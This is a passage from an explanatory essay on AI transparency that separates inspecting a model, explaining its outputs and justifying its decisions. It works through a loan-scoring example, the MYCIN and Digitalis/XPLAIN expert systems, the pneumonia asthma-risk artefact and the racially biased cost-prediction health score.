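# Transparency in AI systems: the difference between inspecting a model and justifying its decisions

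## Inspecting, explaining and justifying: what the words mean

Transparency in artificial intelligence is the extent to which people can find out how an AI system works and why it produces its outputs. Researchers were already pursuing it in the 1970s, when they built medical programs from readable rules. People now want it in credit scoring, hiring software and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but they do not all want to know the same things. An engineer looking for an error wants to examine the system's parts. An applicant turned down by a bank wants to know what led to the refusal. A regulator may be more interested in whether the refusal was acceptable.

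*Inspectability* is how fully people can examine a system's code, weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs), training data, training target and internal activity as it runs. An *explanation* is an account of what produced a given output. A *justification* shows that an output or decision is right, or at least acceptable, by a stated standard.

These definitions are partly a matter of choice, because researchers have never agreed on what the terms mean. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined.

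### A loan score that anyone can read

Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding three weighted inputs:

score = 1 × (annual income in thousands of pounds) + 4 × (years in current job) − 3 × (percentage of past loans in the applicant's postcode that went unpaid)

The bank lends to anyone who scores 50 or more. One applicant earns £42,000, has held her job for five years and lives in a postcode where 8 per cent of past loans went unpaid. Her score is 42 + 20 − 24 = 38, so the bank refuses her a loan.

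Inspection is complete here, because the model is only three weights, a cut-off and one line of arithmetic. The explanation is also exact. Her postcode took away 24 points, and she fell 12 short of the cut-off. With a postcode figure of 4 per cent, she would have scored 50 and got the loan. A colleague with the same salary and five years of service, who lives across the road where the figure is 3 per cent, scores 53 and gets the loan.

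The formula does not show whether the postcode should count at all. The postcode figure is a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The bank wants to know whether this applicant will repay, and the postcode figure records whether her neighbours did. A manager could argue that the proxy is justified if it improves the bank's predictions, but he would need the bank's loan records to show that it does, since the formula contains no evidence for its own weights. The applicant could reply that she has never missed a payment, and that in a city where poor or minority residents live in a few districts, the third term penalises people for living there. The manager is appealing to predictive accuracy and the applicant to fair treatment, and further calculation cannot settle which standard should apply.

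Real credit scores are fairly close to this. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which also adds up weighted inputs, and Lipton notes that the company gives interpretability as a reason for the choice. One input is the applicant's debt ratio, which applicants can improve by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, even though this makes them no more able to repay. A readable model doesn't prevent this, and may even make it easier by showing people which numbers to change.

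### Systems that nobody wrote line by line

If a bank employee chose the −3, someone can ask her why. With most current AI systems, there is nobody to ask, because their behaviour is *learned* from training data rather than written by a programmer. A developer picks the general form of the calculation and a target, and a training procedure then adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples.

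Anyone can read the weights in a short learned formula, but what each weight means depends on the rest of the formula. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Presumably the people most at risk are also the people who get vaccinated, so without those inputs the vaccination weight reflects their higher risk.

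Neural networks make this much worse. A network consists of layers of simple units, each of which combines weighted inputs and passes on a result. Such models have many millions of parameters, according to *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023). Few of them correspond to anything with a name, like income or years in a job. Kathleen Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a patient reader with the weights and an input image could follow every unit's response through the layers and predict the network's label. The reader would still not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each unit contributed. Research in *mechanistic interpretability* tries to fill this gap by finding the computations inside a trained network that produce its behaviour.

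Whether a model is transparent also depends on who is inspecting it. According to Gyevnar and colleagues, the weights of even a simple linear formula will likely mean nothing to a layperson. Hajo Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, takes up the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a process is opaque *to someone at a time* if that person does not then know everything relevant about it. What is relevant depends on what the person wants to find out. Greif also separates opacity about how a model operates from opacity about how it relates to the world. The loan score's operation is fully visible, but a person can know that the formula multiplies 8 by −3 without knowing whether the neighbours' defaults carry any information about whether the applicant will default.

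### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what someone understands about the system. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that take an input to an output. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion when the program ran, including the hardware and the input data.

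In the bank's case, the algorithm is the formula. The code is the program that looks up the postcode, fetches the default rate and does the sum. The run is a single use of that program, here with the applicant's old address, which a clerk typed in by mistake. If she was refused a loan because of that mistake, studying the formula or the code won't help her, because both are correct.

Creel holds that a person can have any of these forms of knowledge without the others, and her cases come mostly from science. Climate modellers add local fixes that make the model work but have no principled basis, and eventually the algorithm on paper may no longer be the one running. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same function with two standard software packages, and the comparison exposed coding errors that their community had not known about. Cosmic rays flip bits in the detectors of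 balloon-borne telescopes, which corrupts the data but leaves the algorithm and code unchanged. Creel classes both this corruption and skewed data as problems with the run. A program that predicts reoffending from prior arrests inherits any racial skew in those arrests, and nobody can see that skew by reading the program.

Machine learning involves two algorithms, one that does the training and one that the training produces. Functional transparency in Creel's sense covers both. With a deep network, people usually understand the training algorithm but not the one it produces.

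Her purpose is to help scientists catch errors and explain what they find. The three forms of transparency help a great deal with that, but they don't justify a decision. Somebody who knew the bank's formula, its code and the fact that 8 per cent was the correct figure on the day would have all three forms, and would still have to settle the argument about postcodes.

### Explanations after the fact

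Lipton's main distinction is instead between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanations, which concern what else users can learn from it. A model can be transparent as a whole, if a person could step through the entire calculation in reasonable time; in its parts, if each input and weight has an intuitive meaning; or in its training procedure, if there are guarantees about where training will end up. He adds that the division is not absolute, because some post-hoc techniques are meant to show what the parameters do.

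A *post-hoc explanation* is one produced after the output, usually by a second, simpler model or in the system's own words. LIME, a widely used method that both Lipton and Creel discuss, uses a simpler model. It probes an opaque model around one case and fits a small linear formula to the outputs. An applicant whom a neural network had refused could thus receive a three-term sum much like the one above, but the sum would describe the fitted formula rather than the network. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what actually produced the output, rather than only sounding plausible. A simple formula can be easy to follow without being faithful. Lipton's clearest illustration is a system in which one model chose actions and a second was trained to put the strategy into words. Researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, without rewarding it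 for matching what the first model was doing.

Faithfulness does not determine how much an explanation should include. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller (2018) surveys over 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concludes that people ask contrastive questions, about why one thing happened rather than another, and accept one or two causes out of very many, with their biases influencing which ones. In the loan case, only the postcode explains why she did not get the loan when her colleague did, but there are several answers to why she did not get it at all. Another £12,000 of income would have brought her to 50, so the bank can truthfully tell her that her income was too low without mentioning her address.

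Miller, following Biran and Cotton, says that a justification shows why a decision is good but need not describe the process that led to it. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. Calling the stop "the lawfully correct and safe action" justifies it without describing how camera images led to braking. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, distinguish justifications, which are good reasons for a decision, from explanations, which are the actual reasons.

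Miller allows that when the aim is to win a user's trust, persuading the user that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. Freiesleben and König disagree, because they think explanations should give people grounds for deciding *whether* to trust a system. Their view is better for anyone who wants to check a system, since an explanation chosen for its persuasiveness is poor evidence about what drove the output.

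An explanation can also omit earlier stages that led to a decision. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, imagines Nora, a competent job applicant whom a company rejects on a learned model's recommendation. Five stages lie behind the rejection: the training data, the learning process, the learned function, the representation of Nora as a set of measured features, and the output for that representation. Kasirzadeh finds that most explanation methods concentrate on the learned function and the output, typically by showing which features counted. They don't explain why the company represented Nora by those features, and they give her no reason to trust the prediction. Similarly, telling the loan applicant that their postcode lowered their score by 24 points doesn't justify including a postcode in the description of a borrower.

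### Where authors use the words differently

These works use the same terms in different ways. Miller uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably to mean the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish the two, calling a system interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably skilled user to follow unaided, and explainable if it comes with an automatically generated account of its outputs. By their definitions, the bank's formula is interpretable but not explainable, because it comes with no such account.

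The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has changed. Lipton used the term for an understanding of the *training* procedure, such as a proof that training will converge on a unique solution. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) keeps his three labels but applies this one to the procedure a trained model uses to generate its output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* does the same. Two papers can therefore both call a model algorithmically transparent while making unrelated claims.

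Gyevnar and colleagues find that researchers in explainable AI treat transparency as a property of algorithms and an end in itself, while in European law it is a means to other things, such as accountability. The terms "justification" and "explanation" also overlap, because Miller defines a justification as something that *explains* why a decision is good. Using "explanation" only for what produced the output removes the overlap.

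### Good reasons and actual reasons

Philosophers of action have an older version of the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates *normative reasons*, which favour an action, from *motivating reasons*, for which someone acts. A normative reason can exist without anybody acting on it. An earlier version of the entry illustrates the difference with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him but favours no action, because she has been faithful. Applied to a model, "motivating reason" is only an analogy for the factor that in fact drove the output, and using the term does not imply that a loan-scoring model deliberates.

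Epistemologists distinguish between having a good reason for a belief (propositional justification) and holding the belief because of that reason (doxastic justification). In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, John Turri describes two jurors who follow the same trial closely and hear the same good evidence. Both correctly conclude that the defendant is guilty, one because of the evidence and the other because the defendant looks suspicious. Both jurors have propositional justification, but only the first has doxastic justification.

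A decision can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose the loan applicant owes a large sum to another lender, which the bank's score does not include, and would have defaulted. The refusal was correct by the bank's own standard, and her debt was a normative reason for it, but the system refused her because of her postcode. An auditor who checks only whether she would have repaid will pass the system, and it will then refuse her neighbour, who has the same job and salary but owes nothing.

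In another of Turri's cases, a juror reasons from the real evidence, but only because she reads in the tea leaves that this evidence points to guilt. She has the right reasons but uses them badly. An account that only lists the inputs a model relied on is likewise not detailed enough to justify trusting the model. A lender's model could rely heavily on missed payments, as most lenders would want, but count them in the applicant's favour because of a quirk in its training data.

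According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the most common account of which reason a belief rests on is causal. A belief rests on a reason if the reason brings it about, or sustains it, in an appropriate way. One version defines this in terms of intervention, so that removing the reason would change the belief. This is easy to test with the loan score, because one can replace the 8 with a 3 and run the sum again.

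A well-known puzzle complicates the causal answer. A superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent of one murder because fortune-telling cards indicate it. He then finds a complicated but sound argument for the client's innocence, but his wish to see a single culprit for a series of murders is so strong that the argument alone could never have convinced him. Keith Lehrer, who devised the case, thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, since only the cards cause the belief. On either view, the lawyer's argument does not explain why he believes its conclusion. Similarly, a system may write a good defence of its output that has nothing to do with how it produced that output, and the quality of the defence will not reveal this.

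### Four requirements

What would someone need before claiming to have checked a system's reasons? The following is a working list, for the later cases to test.

1. An account of what produced the output.
2. Evidence that the account is faithful.
3. A judgement of those reasons by a stated standard.
4. A stated *coverage*, meaning the range of inputs and behaviours for which someone has shown that the account holds.

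For the loan score, all of this is easy except the judgement about postcodes. The sum is the account, rerunning it on the applicant's verified details shows that the account is faithful, and it covers every case because the same formula applies to everyone. With a neural network, there may be no account at all, and one that fits a single case may not fit the next. Lipton warns that changing one pixel can produce a very different map of the pixels that mattered to an image classifier.

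Some writers argue that a demand for justification should replace the demand for transparency, which would remove the first two items from the list. Others would settle for *reliability evidence*, meaning tests and a track record that show a system to be usually right, gathered without looking inside it. Humphreys took roughly this view of scientific computing. Where opacity can't be eliminated, he proposed treating the connection between model and solution as a black box and improving it by trial and error. Creel accepts that a record of success counts for a lot but doesn't think it is enough, partly because looking inside the system is often the only way to verify what a computer has calculated. The bank's rejection of the debt-free neighbour is a problem for both proposals, because until then a track record made up of applicants like the first one would look excellent, and so would a justification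 that cited her debts.

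## Medical programs with readable rules: MYCIN and the Digitalis Advisor

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics. It had hundreds of rules, which a doctor could read in English. Its designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, wanted it to give reasonable explanations as well as good advice, because they thought users would not accept it otherwise. MYCIN did well in several formal evaluations and could print the steps behind its conclusions, but it contained almost nothing about why those steps were medically sound.

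### How MYCIN reached and explained a conclusion

Each MYCIN rule has an "if" part and a "then" part. Most conclusions carry a *certainty factor*, a number for how strongly to believe the conclusion when the "if" part is definitely true. A factor of 1.0 means the conclusion is definite. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example: if an organism is round and its Gram stain (a laboratory dye test) is negative, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

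MYCIN works backwards from a goal, a method called backward chaining. To find out which organism is causing an infection, it collects every rule that draws a conclusion about the organism and tries them in turn. Each condition in a rule becomes a new goal with rules of its own, and the program prompts the doctor for any fact it needs that the rules do not supply. It stores the goals in a tree, along with a record of which rules succeeded and which failed.

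Instead of answering a question, the doctor can type WHY. The program then goes up one level in the tree and prints the rule that needs the answer, separating the conditions it has already established from those still open. If the doctor types HOW, the program goes down the tree and prints where a fact came from. When a user asked how MYCIN knew that an organism was *E. coli*, it listed three rules, the running certainty after each one (0.47, 0.55 and 0.74), and the user's own earlier suggestion of *E. coli* in answer to question 9.

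William Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, prints a consultation about a patient with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences, and the doctor types WHY three times. The first answer is a rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The second is a rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. The third is rule 543, the steroids rule. It has four conditions:

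- the infection is meningitis;
- the only evidence is circumstantial;
- the infection is bacterial;
- the patient is taking corticosteroids.

If all four hold, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

The doctor now knows how MYCIN will use her answer, but not what steroids have to do with *E. coli*. Typing WHY again won't help, because the command only retrieves the rule that uses a fact and the goal that the rule serves. Randall Davis, who wrote the explanation routines, had pointed out this limit. MYCIN did not contain the medical reason, which is that steroids weaken the immune response and leave the patient vulnerable to bacteria that normally live in the body. According to Clancey, it did not even contain the statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

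MYCIN's certainty factors are also hard to interpret. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey notes that the certainty factor in a causal rule combines the strength of the association with how important it is to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment. A doctor who sees 0.4 beside *E. coli* and 0.2 beside *Klebsiella* therefore can't tell whether *E. coli* is twice as likely or scores higher partly because missing it would be worse.

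### The tetracycline rule

Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and was soon lost in the medical jargon. That April he wrote an essay about one rule, which forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under 8. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. He also wondered how anyone could say MYCIN was reasoning if it didn't understand the rule either. His later recollection, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), gives the patient's age in the rule as 7.

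His 1982 report supplies the missing steps. Tetracycline binds in a child's growing bones, a process called chelation. This permanently blackens the teeth, which people regard as an undesirable change to the body, so doctors avoid the drug. The early steps are chemistry and physiology, while the later ones depend on a judgement about what is bad for a patient. MYCIN's rule contains only the first and last steps, the child's age and the prohibition.

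The explanation could always include more steps, but Clancey remarks that these soon involve chemical bonding theory. He thinks the explanation can stop once it reaches something the listener already accepts, such as that people don't want black teeth. This seems right for a student trying to remember the rule.

A doctor who is considering breaking the rule against giving children tetracycline has to weigh stained teeth against the alternative. In Clancey's example, the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would not. Somebody who knows the reason for the rule can then prescribe the drug despite the staining, but MYCIN has no basis for making the exception. The justification therefore helps to determine when the rule applies, which nobody could work out from its wording.

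He gives a second case in which the rules would have failed. Meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not travelled to the San Joaquin Valley, where patients were normally exposed to it. Freak winds had carried the organisms to the Bay Area. A doctor who understood how the infection spreads could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN had only the association between the disease and its usual circumstances.

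Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or did so slowly and tentatively, so it might seem unfair to ask a program for such reasons. He thinks skipping the intermediate steps in the reasoning behind a rule is usually fine, because they stay the same from one patient to the next. But they matter to a student, and to an expert whose patient is unusual.

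The reasons people give can also be false. Teachers had long told medical students to imagine bacteria eating glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the story, but it still helps students remember a correct rule.

### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey returned to the problem when he worked on GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. He had expected to reuse the explanation routines and was surprised by how little they could do for a student. He divided the missing knowledge into three parts:

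- *Strategy* is the plan for deciding what to consider and in what order. For the steroids rule, the plan is to look for factors that widen the range of possible causes.
- *Structure* is the classification of diseases and findings that the plan relies on. Here it includes the point that unusual organisms are more of a concern in patients with weakened defences.
- *Support* is the set of facts that make a rule correct, such as the effect of steroids on the immune system.

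(Clancey uses "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, but support is the part closest to justification in the sense used here.)

The difference is easiest to see in MYCIN's rule 535, the alcoholic rule. It has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the only evidence is circumstantial, the infection is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If they all hold, there is evidence for the bacterium *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). The first three conditions set the context and control the order in which the program pursues its goals. The fourth is there because the people who wrote the rule assumed that children are not alcoholics. Only the fifth is the medical clue that the rule is about, but the conditions look alike on the page, so a reader could easily take all five for medical reasons.

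Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. The program tried competing rules in numerical order, so it would consider alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543). A student watching a consultation might well have assumed that a doctor had chosen the order of the questions.

Clancey's group rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which has an explicit strategy and structure. But when Clancey applied his framework to half a dozen programs, including NEOMYCIN, in fields from speech understanding to molecular genetics, he found that none of them represented support, the facts that justify the rules. He also argued against just rewriting the rules as causal steps, because doctors often cannot confirm those steps directly. For example, they usually infer how an organism entered the body from the diagnosis, rather than using the route as a clue. MYCIN could therefore produce good diagnoses without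 the supporting facts, so its developers had little practical need to include them.

### The Digitalis Advisor's calcium check

William Swartout found the same gap in a program that worked differently. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which Pauker, Silverman and Gorry developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped doctors set doses of the heart drug digitalis. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a toxic dose is only slightly larger than a useful one, and some patients are more sensitive to the drug than others. The Advisor therefore lowered the dose when it detected a condition that raises sensitivity, such as high calcium in the blood.

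The Digitalis Advisor could translate its own code into English. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* reproduces its explanation of the calcium check. If blood calcium is above 10, or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously, the program sets "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75", which cuts the dose by a quarter, and adds hypercalcaemia (high calcium) to a list called the reasons of reduction. Otherwise it sets the factor to 1.00 and takes hypercalcaemia off the list.

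The Digitalis Advisor's explanations are faithful to its code because its routines generate them directly from that code. The alternative at the time was to store a prepared message for each part of the program, but a programmer could change the code and forget to update the message. The Advisor's printouts were still awkward to read because they described its record-keeping as well as its medical reasoning.

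The Digitalis Advisor's explanations also didn't say why calcium should affect the dose, which a doctor would want to know. The "reasons" it listed were only the names of conditions. If a user typed "why?" when the program requested the calcium level, it printed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium.

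The program checks for high calcium because both high calcium and digitalis make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, an effect doctors call increased automaticity. Together they can set off a dangerous rhythm. The programmer used this knowledge to write the check, but the check runs without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

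Users of the Digitalis Advisor did ask for justifications. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself and recorded on tape. The transcripts contained three kinds of question. Some were about method, such as how the program calculated its target for the amount of digitalis in the body. Others were requests for justification, as when one user asked why the program called for a temporary reduction. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The third kind was about the meaning of the program's own questions. When the program asked whether the patient's renal function was stable, one user did not know what to enter for kidneys that were abnormal but not changing.

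The Advisor's explanation routines could answer only the questions about method. Swartout did not formally analyze the transcripts, so they are evidence that people ask for justifications, but not of how often. The confusion about kidneys is a separate problem. A doctor who misunderstands a question can enter the wrong answer, and even a perfect justification of the rule will not correct it.

### XPLAIN: a program that keeps its reasons

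Swartout's (1983) solution, described in *XPLAIN*, was to have an automatic program writer produce the Advisor and record how it did so. The program writer draws on two bodies of medical knowledge that people have entered.

The *domain model* contains facts about causes. High calcium, low potassium and digitalis all increase automaticity, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a condition the model marks as dangerous. Only the *domain principles*, which are general methods for reaching a goal, specify what to do about any of this. Swartout compares the model to what medical students learn in class during their first two years, and the principles to what they pick up from experienced doctors in the next two.

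The goal of the principle behind the calcium check is to anticipate a drug's toxicity. The principle includes a pattern that Swartout calls the *domain rationale*, in which a finding causes a dangerous change that a higher level of the drug also causes. Its method is to reduce the dose if the finding is present and maintain it otherwise. The principle isn't specific to calcium or digitalis, so developers could reuse it for other drugs.

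XPLAIN then builds the program from the top down.

1. The writer starts with the goal "Administer Digitalis" and divides it into smaller goals, including one to anticipate toxicity.
2. It selects the principle for that goal and searches the domain model for everything that fits the pattern. In a simplified version of the model, the matches are high calcium and low potassium.
3. It copies the method once for each match and fills in the names. One copy becomes an instruction to reduce the dose of digitalis if calcium is high.
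4. It works out how to combine the copies for a patient who has both conditions. Two reductions are appropriate only if neither condition causes the other and their effects at least add up, so the writer checks the model for both. It also requires each reduction to be a multiplication, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose.
5. It continues dividing goals until only basic operations such as multiplication are left.

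The result is a tree of goals called the *refinement structure*. The lowest level is the working program, and the levels above it record what each step is for.

Suppose the new program requests a patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?". The explanation routine finds the current step in the tree and goes up to the goal above it, anticipating digitalis toxicity, which becomes the first sentence of the answer. It then retrieves the principle that produced the step and fills in the facts that matched to give the medical reasons: low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and digitalis also increases automaticity. The last sentence is the step itself, reducing the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks the same question about calcium, the answer is shorter and points out the similarity to potassium.

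XPLAIN gives better reasons than the old printouts did, but how it obtains them matters more. It put the calcium check in the program because calcium matched the pattern, so the printed reason, unlike the superstitious lawyer's sound argument, is the one that led to the result.

### Testing the justification

Having to write down the reasons exposed a mistake in the old Advisor. It treated myxoedema, a disease of low thyroid function, as another condition that makes patients sensitive to digitalis, with a reduction factor of 0.67. When Swartout wrote the domain model and the principle, myxoedema did not fit, because its effect did not add to the others in the way the principle required. The medical literature showed that myxoedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, rather than making patients more sensitive to it. It therefore belonged in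 the calculation of how fast the patient excretes the drug. Nobody could have found this mistake by checking the old printout against the code, since the two agreed and neither contained a claim about how myxoedema works.

But people found the mistake by comparing the reasons with the medical literature. XPLAIN has no such independent check on its domain model. If a developer had entered myxoedema as a cause of increased automaticity, with an effect that adds to the others, XPLAIN's program writer would have produced both an unwarranted rule and a fluent justification of it. Users could not easily have questioned the model either. Swartout lists explanations of the domain model as a possible extension, and he admits that XPLAIN could not explain its test for whether effects are additive, although that is partly a medical question.

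XPLAIN also does not justify the *size* of a reduction. When the writer needs a number, the developer supplies it. The old Advisor acted when calcium was above 10 and used a factor of 0.75. In Swartout's examples from XPLAIN, the threshold is 11 and the factor is 0.8, which reduces a dose of 0.25 to 0.20. A patient with a calcium level of 10.5 would lose a quarter of the dose under the first version and none of it under the second, yet the account of automaticity supports both equally well. This omission is serious because the drug's toxic dose is so close to its useful one, and a doctor could easily miss it when the rest of the answer is so reasonable.

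### Clancey's second thoughts

In 1982 Clancey thought of support as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he had changed his mind and called a justification a *design rationale*, which should describe the shortcomings of the previous version in light of how people had used it. He thought any number of rationales for or against a rule were possible as circumstances changed, and that the program's goals might change too.

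Swartout had already described a case that fits this view. A later version of the Digitalis Advisor replaced the fixed dose reduction for low potassium with one that depended on how low the level was. A doctor who had used the old version might wonder why a slightly low reading now produced a much smaller reduction. Swartout suggested that XPLAIN could store old versions, along with the reasons for each change, to explain such differences.

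Clancey also concluded that whether a design is a "glass box" depends on how it relates to the practices of a community, not on the system alone, an idea he credits to Wenger. On this view, someone who has memorized MYCIN's classification of diseases still needs to know where it came from, what it glosses over and how doctors settle disagreements about it. If he could start again, he wrote, he would give medical students the original MYCIN and challenge them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic and explain why it failed.

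His revision is more convincing for some parts of a justification than for others. Whether stained teeth are an acceptable side effect depends on the patient and on what other drugs are available. But myxoedema affects the kidneys in the same way whoever is using the program, so the old Advisor was wrong about it for every community of doctors. Still, Swartout corrected that error by finding a fault in the design and revising it, much as Clancey recommends.

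### When nobody wrote the rules

The reasons behind a program's rules can be recovered if the people who wrote the rules are still available. Clancey's group spent many hours with the people who had written MYCIN's rules, working out what the rules were for. Swartout considered using a program to analyse finished code and infer the principles behind it. He expected this to be difficult because the analyser would need about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN, and more than one set of reasons might account for the same code. But there were reasons to find, because someone had written the code with a purpose.

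The individual rules in a learned model have no such history. Suppose a training procedure had derived the tetracycline rule from hospital records in which doctors rarely gave the drug to young children. The developers could explain why they chose those records and that training target, but they could say only that the rule itself fitted the data. A pharmacologist could still justify the rule by supplying the steps from growing bones to black teeth. But she would have to construct that justification herself and test it, because an explanation of a real pattern can be false, as it was with the bacteria that eat glucose.

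## Two medical risk models: what reading a model reveals and what it misses

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions were trying to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. A learning program derived a dangerous rule from hospital records, which was that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe this case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and show that a newer kind of readable model learns the same pattern from the data.

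Doctors could find that fault by reading the model. Many American health systems use a score to choose patients for extra care. Reading that score would not have been enough to find its fault, because the developers had trained it to predict the wrong thing.

### An additive model of pneumonia risk

Caruana's team used a *generalised additive model*. Like the loan score, it adds up a contribution from each input, but the contribution need not be a fixed weight times the input. It can follow any curve, which the training procedure fits to the data:

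risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Each curve depends on a single input, so a person can plot it and see how much any value of that input adds to the score. The team's version also has a few terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, which people can view as heat maps.

The score is in log odds, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts it to a probability. Each extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. Suppose the baseline is −2.2, a risk of about 10 per cent, and most terms add nothing for a particular patient. If she is 86, the age curve adds 0.35, which raises her risk to about 14 per cent. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, raising it to about 30 per cent or more.

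The team had data on 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 per cent died. The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 inputs and ten pairs of inputs, which was few enough for a doctor to look at every graph.

### Why asthma lowered the risk

The asthma graph sloped downwards, so a patient with asthma got a lower predicted risk than an otherwise identical patient without it. This matched the data. Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept asthma patients alive.

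The graph doesn't show any of this. A reader who knew no medicine would see that asthma lowered the score and cancer raised it, and would have no more reason to doubt one effect than the other. The researchers objected to the asthma term because they knew asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and could explain it because they knew how hospitals treated asthma patients with pneumonia.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the 1990s project, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They were more worried about patterns they had not found. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also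 learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct this by changing the weight for asthma.

An expert can edit the 2015 model in the same way, by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph. Deleting the term removes asthma from the score, which is still wrong if asthma patients are at much higher risk outside hospital. To redraw the graph, the expert needs a number for that risk. The records are a poor source because they mostly describe asthma patients who got intensive care, so the expert has to supply the number, much as XPLAIN's developers had to supply the size of each dose reduction.

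The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the team found that the dataset contained no readings in that range. Whoever compiled it had apparently entered normal rates as 0. The age graph jumped at 67 and again at 86. The team wondered whether retirement or a change of insurance explained the first jump, and whether doctors treated patients over 85 differently, but could not rule out an artefact of the model.

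These terms attracted attention because they looked strange, but treatment can also distort terms that look normal. Suppose a condition is very dangerous if untreated, but hospitals treat it well enough to bring deaths down almost to the average. Its term would then raise the predicted risk only slightly. A doctor would expect the condition to raise the risk, so she might not notice that the increase was far too small for a patient about to be sent home.

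### A score for extra care

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product.

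At the hospital in the study, the programme automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who received background information and considered whether the patients would benefit.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 and linked them to medical records and insurance claims. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, though the two groups should have been about equally sick if the score measured need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at a given score.

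The researchers then simulated enrolment without this gap. They compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the white patient was healthier. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

### Accurate predictions of cost

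The developers had trained the score to predict each patient's total medical costs over the coming year. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race.

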